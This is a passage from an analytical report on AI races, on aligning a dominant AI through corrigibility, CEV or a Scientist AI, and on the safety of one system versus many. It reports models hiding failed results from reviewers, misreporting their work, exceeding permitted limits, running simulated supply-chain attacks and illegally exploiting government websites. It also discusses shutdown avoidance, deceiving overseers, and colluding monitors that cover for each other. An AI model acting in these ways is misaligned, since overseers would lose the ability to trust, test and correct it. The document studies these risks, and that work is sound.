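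Katzke and Futerman therefore reject the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Holding back is then worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. Holding back is better whenever q is above one-ninth, so even quite weak evidence of the rival's restraint would justify it.

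The numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 11 instead of 2, each side would race whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons for thinking that a lone winner would gain little, but a government that trusted its engineers and generals might disagree. The model also represents each state as a single actor, although a ruler might welcome a monopoly that left the country's citizens worse off.

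*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when restraint would serve a state's own interests. In its model, each of two states either pauses or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both fear losing control enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If they fear losing control much less than losing the race, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. In between, some conditions match Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, but in others the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. Trust wouldn't solve that problem, because the follower would race even if it were sure that the leader had stopped.

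In their model, doubt about whether superintelligence is possible can also make a pause more attractive, while confidence encourages racing. Recent progress may therefore strengthen the case for both, by making people more afraid of superintelligence and more certain that somebody can build it. Roussel and colleagues see the fear growing, and cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. In the model, however, the choice depends on how governments see the danger, and Rendall and colleagues judge that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment while pursuing "global AI dominance".

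Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to a preventive war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and attacking a nuclear power over its data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Their more immediate worry is that the United States will create the competitor it fears, since China might start racing if it believed America already was. In October 2026 they saw no clear public sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first, and they traced most talk of a race to American sources, including technology companies with an interest in looser regulation.

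### Coordination without a single power

The dangers behind these arguments are real, even if the race for supremacy is a bad answer to them. Removing these dangers would take reliable coordination on a small number of very dangerous activities. Bostrom lists wars between great powers, arms races in weapons of mass destruction, the development of potential black balls, and the very worst cases of shared damage, such as his extreme version of global warming. He says that one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would, in theory, be enough. A treaty that its parties could verify might also be enough.

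A majority vote is a better remedy for the unilateralist's curse than a single decision-maker. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule under which the tallest member of a group always decides. In the example of the five companies, this rule would cut the chance of a harmful release from 58% to 16%. A majority vote would cut it to about 3%, because three of the five would have to make the same mistake.

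A vote works only if the losing side accepts the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each alter the world's climate. Four agree to follow a majority vote, while the fifth wants to take part but intends to alter the climate whatever the result. The case for an authority with real power is strongest here, because someone would have to stop the fifth country.

Scientists have sometimes paused risky research without a central authority to enforce the pause. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. None of them had to fear that a colleague who broke the pause would gain power over all the others. Governments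 that believe AI could give a rival a decisive strategic advantage would have that fear, and would want proof that their rivals had stopped.

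## Whether a dominant AI could be aligned

A government or joint project that ended the race would still have to make its AI behave well. Today's developers can retrain a model that misbehaves, or stop selling it. A planetary-scale AI could prevent that, for example by copying itself onto other computers or deceiving the people in charge of it. It would have to accept correction even though it could refuse, or have goals so good that it never needed correction. Either quality would have to last as the AI improved itself and met situations its makers had not foreseen. The makers would also need good evidence that it would last before they gave the AI any power.

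### Goals good enough to need no correction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of superintelligence, thought it was a mistake to give such a system a fixed list of today's values. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that the AI should work out what people would want if they understood their situation better. Suppose you want a diamond that is in box B, but you choose box A because you think the diamond is there. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which you still want box B.

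The AI would use detailed information about human minds to predict what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had spent longer growing up together. It would act only where these predicted wishes agreed. Yudkowsky wanted objections to count for more than approval, so that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might override a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The outcome could be anything from a few background rules to the design of a different AI.

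Nobody knows how to make such a prediction. People's views depend on the order in which they learn things and on who they talk to, so two reasonable methods of extrapolation might lead the same person to opposite conclusions. Errors would also be hard to spot, because a surprising conclusion could come from a correct extrapolation or from a bug in the program. Yudkowsky considered letting one person, a "Last Judge", inspect the predicted outcome and decide whether to veto it. That person might reject a good future because it looked strange, or approve a bad one without understanding it. Yudkowsky later came to think the overall plan should be attempted only after people had learned to align less ambitious systems.

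Goertzel's AI Nanny has more limited aims. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny* (2012), he imagines a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. Its makers require it to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and to stop people from developing technologies that threaten its work. It must not change its goals or quickly raise its own intelligence, and it should avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years, it must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI. Until then, people would have time to learn how to build that successor safely.

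These limits are hard to write. To know what a strong majority would oppose, the Nanny must predict what eight billion people would think of plans they have never heard of, which is a smaller version of Yudkowsky's problem. The handover could also fail. A more intelligent AI is the kind of technology that might threaten the Nanny's work, so the Nanny could keep finding reasons to postpone the handover. Goertzel wants the Nanny to listen to thoughtful people who believe it has misunderstood its goals, but the Nanny would decide whether they were right. If it decided wrongly, a mistake in the original list could last for two centuries.

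### An AI that accepts correction

A corrigible AI lets people correct it, retrain it or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong set out what this requires in *Corrigibility* (2015). The AI must tolerate its programmers' attempts to change it, and preferably help with them, and it must not deceive or manipulate the programmers. If a safety mechanism breaks, the AI should repair it or at least report the fault. It must also remain correctable when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

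It is difficult to build an AI that accepts being shut down, because an AI with a goal usually has a reason to stay switched on. Suppose an AI values finishing its task at 10 and shutting down when someone presses a button at 2. A press lowers the total it can achieve by 8, so it has a reason to disable the button or deceive whoever might press it. If its programmers raise the value of shutting down to 15, the AI gains 5 from a press and might frighten people into pressing. Armstrong's solution is to add a correction that exactly cancels the difference. With shutdown worth 2, the correction is 8, so the AI does equally well whether or not anyone presses the button.

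An indifferent AI also has no reason to keep the button working. It would not make even a small effort to repair a broken one, and it might build other systems that ignored the button. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

To make a dominant AI corrigible, its makers would have it follow the instructions of a chosen authority, such as a company board, a government or an international council. The AI could do this without a theory of what is good for humanity, but it would need a way to recognise the authority after a disputed election, a coup or the theft of a password. The authority would also need to understand what it was approving. If council members had to choose between two plans for the world economy, they would probably rely on the AI to explain both, and it could steer their decision through its explanations without disobeying or lying.

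### An AI that only answers questions

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, would rather build a system with no goals about the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI". One part of it would generate theories to explain the data it receives, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Each answer would be a probability that accounted for all the plausible theories. The system would not choose actions, so it would have no reason to gain power or avoid being shut down.

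Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI that does act. It would estimate the probability that each proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was above a threshold. The threshold would have to be extremely low, because even with a limit of one in a million, an AI that took a million actions a day, each just under the limit, could cause about one serious harm a day.

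The main weakness of the Scientist AI design is that users can easily turn it into an agent. A short program could ask it which action was most likely to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. Nobody has yet shown that training can produce a superhuman predictor with no aims of its own. Even if it can, a Scientist AI could not stop a dangerous project elsewhere by itself. People or another AI would have to act on its warnings, and the outcome would still depend on their goals.

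### The evidence from current models

Developers cannot yet guarantee much simpler things in systems much weaker than a dominant AI. On 29 November 2026, the directors of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister that there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. They also judged that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The prime minister released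 the letter while calling for an international agreement on human control of AI.

Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers in the institute's tests. It also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could see the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Because the extra evidence made the model a worse reviewer, this is a bad sign for plans to have AI systems supervise one another. The model suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs.

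OpenAI had already confirmed in September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said that the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within its permitted tasks and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). It is encouraging that OpenAI's tests caught the problem. But the model had become less reliable in two of the ways that matter most for human control, so developers cannot assume that alignment will improve with each new version.

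In simulations run by the AI Security Institute, the earlier GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, inserting malicious code into software that other people rely on. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the model created fake identities to do this, though it touched no real systems. Also in September, OpenAI said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Slashdot, *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively*, 2026).

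In October 2026, Anthropic reported that some of its AI agents had acted illegally by exploiting flaws in government websites. Dhar and Sedoc (2026) cite the case in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* as an example of how current AI designs cannot ensure that a system acts as people intend, and they see no obvious fix.

Attempts to improve a model's behaviour can also hide bad behaviour. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model might learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many and stop mentioning them. In either case, anyone who read only the reasoning would think the model was becoming more honest.

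As far as anyone can tell, none of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models was trying to take over the world. Some of the failures may come from models persisting too long in trying to finish a task. Such persistence would still be very dangerous in an AI with no rival, because people could be in the way of almost any large task.

### What dominance makes harder

Every AI developer faces these problems to some extent, but a dominant AI would have to work the first time. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. Developers cannot safely test an AI on these inputs, because a failure would be the disaster they wanted to prevent. They have to test it where it lacks the power to do much harm and hope that it behaves the same way when it has that power. For a planetary-scale AI, the gap between these two situations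 is enormous, because no test can put it in charge of the world.

Even perfect test results cannot rule out failures. If an AI passes n independent tests without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because the chance of passing every test, (1 − p)^n, falls to about 5% when the failure rate p is 3/n. A thousand passes in a row are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million decisions. More tests would lower this limit, but the calculation assumes that the AI behaves the same in tests as in real use.

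An AI that suspects it is being tested may behave unusually well, so it may seem aligned when it is not. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models now understand their situation so well that developers are losing the ability to observe how they behave when they believe nobody is watching. The researcher expects models to increasingly seem aligned even when they are not. A model may also mistake the real world for a test and do things it would otherwise avoid. A dominant AI that did this could cause terrible damage without any ill intent.

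An AI could also become dominant before its official launch. According to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), risks are now emerging earlier, during AI development. In July 2026, OpenAI agents went beyond the limits of a test in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A committee chair in the UK Parliament later asked ministers how confident they were that developers were testing their systems properly before deployment. If an AI became powerful enough during training to dominate the world, a test at the end of training would be too late.

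Dominance also removes outside checks that might correct an AI's mistakes. Customers can leave a company whose model behaves badly, competitors can point out the model's faults, and governments can shut the model down. If one AI controls the economy and the armed forces, all of these responses depend on its cooperation. Small errors could then accumulate. If the AI's goals have a 99% chance of surviving each redesign it makes of itself, the chance that they survive 100 redesigns is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Outsiders might stop this early by inspecting new versions and rejecting faulty ones, but a dominant AI could ignore them.

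Somebody must also choose whose values the AI follows. Different countries and communities can try different answers if there are several AI systems, but with a single dominant system the choice is made for everyone. Yudkowsky wanted to consult all of humanity partly so that nobody would have a reason to fight over who programmed the AI. But people's wishes may not combine into a consistent whole, even if each person's wishes are sensible. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three policies as follows.

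| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personal freedom | Less suffering | Protecting nature |
| 2 | Less suffering | Protecting nature | Personal freedom |
| 3 | Protecting nature | Personal freedom | Less suffering |

Suppose two-thirds of people prefer freedom to less suffering, two-thirds prefer less suffering to protecting nature, and two-thirds prefer protecting nature to freedom. Whichever of the three the AI put first, two-thirds of people would prefer another. Yudkowsky hoped that more knowledge would remove such disagreements, but it might not. If it didn't, his rule would have the AI leave the matter alone. But an all-powerful AI that does nothing still favours whoever is happy with things as they are.

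The other designs leave the choice to somebody. A corrigible AI follows the values of its authority. Goertzel's Nanny AI follows a strong majority, at least on what it must avoid. A Scientist AI needs someone to define harm and decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Obedience and independence

Corrigibility protects people against an AI with bad values, but not against an authority with bad values. An obedient AI could help its owners seize power, and it would then serve whoever succeeded them. One remedy is to give the AI some values of its own, so that it refuses to help with a massacre or a coup. How much this helps depends on whether the AI also lets people retrain it.

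| What the AI does | If its ruler is bad | If its own values are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order and accepts retraining | The ruler can use it for anything | People can correct it |
| Refuses terrible orders but accepts retraining | The ruler has to retrain it first | People can correct it |
| Refuses terrible orders and resists retraining | It can block the ruler | Nobody can correct it |

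One compromise is an AI that refuses terrible orders but accepts retraining, like a soldier who will not fire on a crowd but does not start a mutiny. Its refusals work well against an ordinary criminal, who cannot retrain it, but a ruler who controls the training process can remove them. The AI could protect its principles by resisting retraining, but an AI with terrible principles would also resist.

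Corrigibility and resistance to a tyrant conflict where it matters most, and better engineering alone cannot resolve this. The makers could safely let the AI resist a tyrant if they knew its values were good, but they want corrigibility because they don't know this. A compromise therefore needs institutions too. For example, retraining could require the agreement of several bodies that do not answer to the same ruler. A ruler could not then remove the AI's principles alone, and people could still fix a fault. This arrangement would last only as long as those bodies stayed independent.

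### Proofs, AI researchers and extra time

Some researchers hope to replace tests with mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and others, proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI will meet the specification in the model, or puts a limit on the probability that it won't. If the AI controlled a dam, the model would cover rainfall, the reservoir and the gates, and the specification would set a maximum water level. The verifier would then check the AI against every flood in the model, including floods that no engineer could stage as a test.

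Safety proofs may become easy to write, since an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can probably prove a great deal about software. But a proof covers only a model of the world, and the model might be wrong. If a verifier shows that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the proof guarantees only that the overall risk is no more than about 1%. Engineers can check their model of a dam against centuries of experience, but nobody has a comparable model of human society, or a formal definition of harm that most people would accept. Proofs could help more with parts of the problem, such as securing the computers that run a powerful AI.

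Dhar and Sedoc call hard guarantees from the technology "practically impossible". They draw on building DBOT, a group of cooperating AI agents that values companies in the style of a well-known finance professor. They would rather regulate how people use AI, through legislation and monitoring by the companies themselves. This makes sense for a stock-valuation system, whose owners have to obey the law. It offers much less protection against a dominant AI, because nobody could enforce the rules. If guarantees are impossible, that is a reason not to build such an AI.

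Carlsmith is more hopeful that developers can manage without proofs. His plan has four steps. First, developers make sure that an AI follows instructions in situations where it could not successfully go rogue. Second, they check that it isn't merely pretending. Third, they study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they can predict what it would do with real power. Finally, they give it instructions that rule out going rogue. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training will produce an AI with alien motives, and that a superintelligence with such motives would destroy us. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith replies that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Safe instruction-following is a much easier target than perfect values, but the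 second step requires developers to detect pretence, which is harder when models recognise tests.

Carlsmith also wants to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. This could be a huge advantage, since thousands of AI systems could research alignment day and night. However, AI needs a clear measure of success, and alignment has no equivalent of a benchmark score. Epoch AI caught models reporting lucky runs as progress only because it could measure the true gain. If an AI made a similar claim about a new alignment technique, people might discover the error only after relying on it. AI would be most useful for work that people can check, such as finding faults in other models or building better tests.

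A sole developer would have more time to work on alignment, because it could postpone a powerful model for years without losing customers or a war to a rival. Developers in competition sometimes hold models back too, but probably not for as long. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the middle of a race, and the AI Security Institute had tested its successor by the end of November.

Slowing AI development helps only if researchers can learn something in the extra time. In the personal statement, the OpenAI researcher doubts that slower progress would be enough, because future experiments may reveal almost nothing new about how models would behave without human control. That may be too pessimistic, since researchers can also study a model's internal workings or return to weaker models that do not recognise tests. But the argument suggests that a pause would be more valuable early on, while developers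 can still find out how their models behave unobserved. If GPT-6.2 Astra already suspects a test in 85% of runs, that period may be nearly over.

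## Whether one system is safer and stronger than many

If developers can't be sure that a powerful AI is aligned, the number of such systems matters. Five systems have five chances to go wrong, but when one does, the other four might stop it. Whether five are safer than one depends on how many must fail to cause a catastrophe and how often they fail together.

### The arithmetic of failure

Suppose each of n systems has a probability p of failing dangerously, and that they fail independently. If any one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n, as with the unilateralist's curse. When p is 5%, the risk is 5% with one system and 23% with five. If a catastrophe requires all the systems to fail, the risk is p^n, which for five systems is about one in three million.

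Real systems are unlikely to fail independently, because developers train on much of the same text and copy one another's methods. Suppose each system fails with probability p, and a fraction b of its failures comes from a cause that affects all the systems at once. The shared cause then has probability bp, and each system fails for its own reasons with probability of about (1 − b)p, so the chance that all n systems fail is about bp + ((1 − b)p)^n. If p is 5% and b is 0.3, a second system cuts the risk from 5% to 1.6%, but three more only reduce it to 1.5%, almost all of which comes from the shared cause.

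| Failures needed for a catastrophe | Five independent systems | Five systems, 30% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 23% | 18% |
| Three | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Five | 0.00003% | 1.5% |

Similar systems tend to fail together. This makes them a little safer than independent systems when a single failure is enough to cause harm, but much more dangerous when the systems are supposed to check one another.

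A single AI could help someone release a deadly virus, or disable all its rivals within hours, even if every other AI worked as intended. If an AI tried to gain power slowly, other systems could notice, warn people and help to cut off that AI's computers. If there were five systems and it took three to overpower the other two, three would have to fail for such an attempt to succeed. Much of the disagreement about whether one AI is safer than many is about whether attack will be easier than defence, which nobody knows yet.

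The table also assumes that p stays the same however many systems there are, but a race between developers would probably raise it. With b at 0.3 and all five systems having to fail, competition could raise p from 5% to almost 17% before five systems became as dangerous as a single carefully developed one. If one failure is enough, five systems are more dangerous even without a race.

A single system can also have several safeguards, but how much they help depends on whether they fail independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail at once in one of every ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail 10% of the time, so ten safeguards protect no better than one. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven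 general ways of failing, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers' unwillingness to pay for safety. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, with some notable differences.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Nobody can measure b for AI takeovers, but several researchers have measured how often models make the same ordinary mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one of their datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more than 33% of the time.

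Models from the same company tended to make the same mistakes more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this continues, better models will be less useful as checks on one another. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others, and the graders overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. An AI that supervises another could likewise overlook a fault they share.

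Under a standard formula, k models with an average error correlation of r are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent models. Adding similar models without limit would raise that only to about 2.6. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

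All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in a thousand. Since the models were wrong 32% of the time on average, b was about 0.16 in this test. However, Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

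Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems, which have clearer answers. Every model failed on the same 5.2% of the problems in one set, but a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. This is a serious problem for estimating the safety of several AI systems by comparing them two at a time. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 5.2% comes from only 17 problems.

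Different models also make similar forecasting errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies of the same model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

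These results are strong evidence against relying on a vote among AI systems, but weaker evidence against having several. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a test in which models that failed on the same question gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If a single model's objection is enough to make people investigate, and they can tell whether it is correct, 15 models could catch most of the best model's mistakes. Without a way to check, people would not know which of the many objections to believe.

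None of these tests involves a model with a motive to deceive. Two AI systems might make the same legal mistakes but have different goals, in which case each might report the other's attempt to gain power. Or the training methods that give them the same mistakes might also give them the same bad motives. The evidence makes independence a poor default assumption, but it doesn't give a value of b for the failures that matter most.

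### A general intelligence made of many agents

Several systems could also combine into something more capable than any of them. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this a "patchwork AGI". They describe a group of agents that can write a financial report together, although none of them could do it alone. One searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse the trends, and a fourth assigns the work and puts the results together.

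They expect such groups to spread because the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks. Businesses often buy a cheaper model that is good enough, and developers give models special tools and instructions for particular jobs. Shared communication standards then let the agents find and hire one another. General ability could build up gradually this way, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better system for assigning tasks. People might not notice at first, because developers usually test models one at a time.

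The case has weakened a little since December 2025. Tomašev and colleagues pointed out then that most models could not complete software tasks that took people more than three hours, but leading agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Specialists are less necessary when one model can do a whole job. The economic argument doesn't depend on that limit, however, because a company with a highly capable general model would still have reason to use a cheap one for routine work.

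They propose four layers of protection. The first is a controlled market in which the agents trade services. People or monitored gateways would control what enters and leaves the market, and each agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner. An agent might have to deposit money before taking on a risky task and lose the deposit if it behaved maliciously. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading if the agents began buying computing power or creating new tools unusually fast.

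The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, such as resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to stop it. In the third, human overseers and monitoring software look for clusters of agents that are becoming an "intelligence core". The fourth consists of laws, insurance and limits on monopolies.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a market of many AI agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers could regulate visible transactions instead of trying to understand how one system works internally. This is an advantage if the agents have to use the market. But agents could agree on hidden signals, and their owners could take them elsewhere if the rules slowed them down. An agent that spends extra time on safety checks may also lose business to one that skips them, so the designers would have to make safety certificates valuable to customers.

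The market would also need central bodies to keep the register of identities and operate the emergency stops. Powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might capture these bodies and use the safeguards as weapons. A system of many agents can therefore have a single point of failure even when no single agent dominates it.

### When many agents interact badly

A group of agents can produce a bad result even if each one behaves well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they have the same goal but fail to work together, like two drivers who swerve the same way to avoid a crash. They come into conflict when their goals differ. If two hostile states each have a perfectly obedient AI, the AIs' alignment does not prevent conflict between the states. Agents collude when they cooperate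 where people want them to compete, for example when pricing programs learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely. Agents may hide information from one another or be unable to make believable promises. Competition may favour aggressive agents, and agents that keep adapting to one another may create feedback loops. Small changes can spread through a network, and an attacker can use one compromised agent to reach the rest. Finally, a group may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has. Most of the formulas for multiple systems leave out these interactions because they treat each failure as happening inside one system.

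Putting all the agents under one owner would remove some of these dangers, because the agents would no longer be working for rival owners and could share information freely. They could still miscoordinate, and a successful attack on one might work on all of them. Single ownership would not really solve collusion either. People worry about collusion because competitors that cooperate can behave like a monopoly, and a single owner would already be one.

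Collusion is especially dangerous when AI systems are supposed to supervise one another. The risk is p^n only if a healthy system will report a faulty one. If the systems can gain more by covering for each other, one faulty system might be enough to cause a failure.

### Is one aligned system easier to guarantee?

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from these dangers and would prefer one well-understood system to many interacting ones. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, reply that this preference rests on comparing an ideal single system with a badly managed group. They call AI "solipsistic" when its developers treat the rest of the world as a fixed background. Such a system learns from old data, and its developers test it on questions that don't change in response to its answers. But in real use, people, institutions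 and other AI systems react to what it does.

One example of the problem involves three AI services that book restaurant tables. Each service learns to make phantom bookings to secure as many seats as possible for its customers. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and prices rise because demand appears high. The restaurants are fully booked but have empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get a meal, even though every system has done what its designers asked. The more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in its data, the more reason others have to change their behaviour and destroy the pattern.

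Trivedi and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could simply rely on predicting these reactions. First, nobody has data on how the world will respond to a system unlike any before it, and people may change their behaviour because they know the system is predicting it. Second, people in an open society expect to be able to challenge important decisions, and even an accurate prediction of what they would accept does not give them the chance to object.

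The first reason is weaker against a dominant AI. An AI can predict people more easily if it can stop them from doing anything unexpected, so one with overwhelming power might succeed without cooperating. It would make the world more predictable by making people less free. The second reason therefore matters more, but it is about what a dominant AI ought to do, so it doesn't show that such an AI would fail.

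In their exchange with the defenders of one aligned system, Trivedi and colleagues accept that several systems can race, collude or reach a deadlock. They answer that societies have long used laws, regulators and reputations to manage such problems. A single system has no backup if its alignment is slightly wrong, and no competitor to expose the mistake. They cite the internet, immune systems and ecosystems as distributed systems that survive the failure of their parts.

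The comparison with ecosystems may overstate the resilience of having many AI systems. A forest with many species can survive a disease that kills one of them, but a plantation of one species may not, and the studies of shared errors suggest that today's models have some of the same vulnerability as the plantation. Most of the argument also concerns how developers train and test AI, rather than how many systems exist. The maker of a single system could test it among people and programs that adapt to it, and ten companies could each build a solipsistic AI. Neither side has shown that its preferred arrangement would be safe.

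### Dispersed knowledge

A single system might be safer than many but worse at running things. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument for this in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which explains why central planners do worse than markets. The knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows what the neighbours want this week, and an engineer knows which machine is about to break. Much of this knowledge changes quickly, and people often can't put it into words.

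In Hayek's account, prices let people respond to facts they don't know. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers around the world use less of it. They don't need to know that the mine has closed, and nobody has to work out how much each of them should give up. A planner would have to collect all the relevant facts, calculate an answer and send out instructions before the facts changed.

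AI weakens this argument because it can collect and process far more information than a planning ministry could. The economist Oskar Lange, who died in 1965, had already suggested that a computer could take less than a second to solve equations that a market solves slowly. An AI with sensors in every factory and an assistant on every phone could also learn things that nobody had written down, and it could run copies of itself wherever there was information to collect.

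Some problems remain that computing power alone doesn't solve. People may lie to a planner if the truth would cost them money, whereas buyers in a market have to pay for what they claim to want. Some knowledge also doesn't exist until people act. For example, an inventor discovers whether customers want a product by trying to sell it. The economy would also become harder to predict if everyone had their own capable AI, because the people would be improving along with the planner.

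A single owner could also use prices. The copies of a dominant AI might bid against one another for chips and electricity, much as departments of a large company sometimes charge each other for services. Because the copies would share a goal, they would have less reason to lie to one another than competing firms do, though people outside the system would still have reasons to hide what they knew. The knowledge problem is therefore a good argument against sending every decision to one central computer, but a much weaker one against a single owner with millions of agents.

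### How well one owner can direct many agents

Some evidence on central direction comes from small teams of AI agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with teams organised in four ways. In a centralised team, one agent gave out the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the members debated until they agreed. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and a program simply joined their answers together. A hybrid team had both a leader and some direct discussion between members.

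The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement of agents, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools and a similar computing budget, so a team couldn't outscore a single agent just by doing more work. The table shows the change in average score compared with a single agent.

| Task | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
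| Financial analysis | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −3% | −5% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −50% | −42% | −70% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because different agents could study news, company filings and business operations at the same time. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object, while a team used much of its budget on messages about these steps. Across all the tasks, teams were on average no better than a single agent. They tended to do worse than a single agent when it already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, which suggests that teams will be useful less often as models improve.

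Centralised teams contained mistakes better than independent agents. Independent agents multiplied errors by 17.2 and centralised teams by 4.4, on a measure that estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures. The share of tasks that went wrong rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The independent agents were also at a disadvantage because their setup had no step for comparing answers or voting on them.

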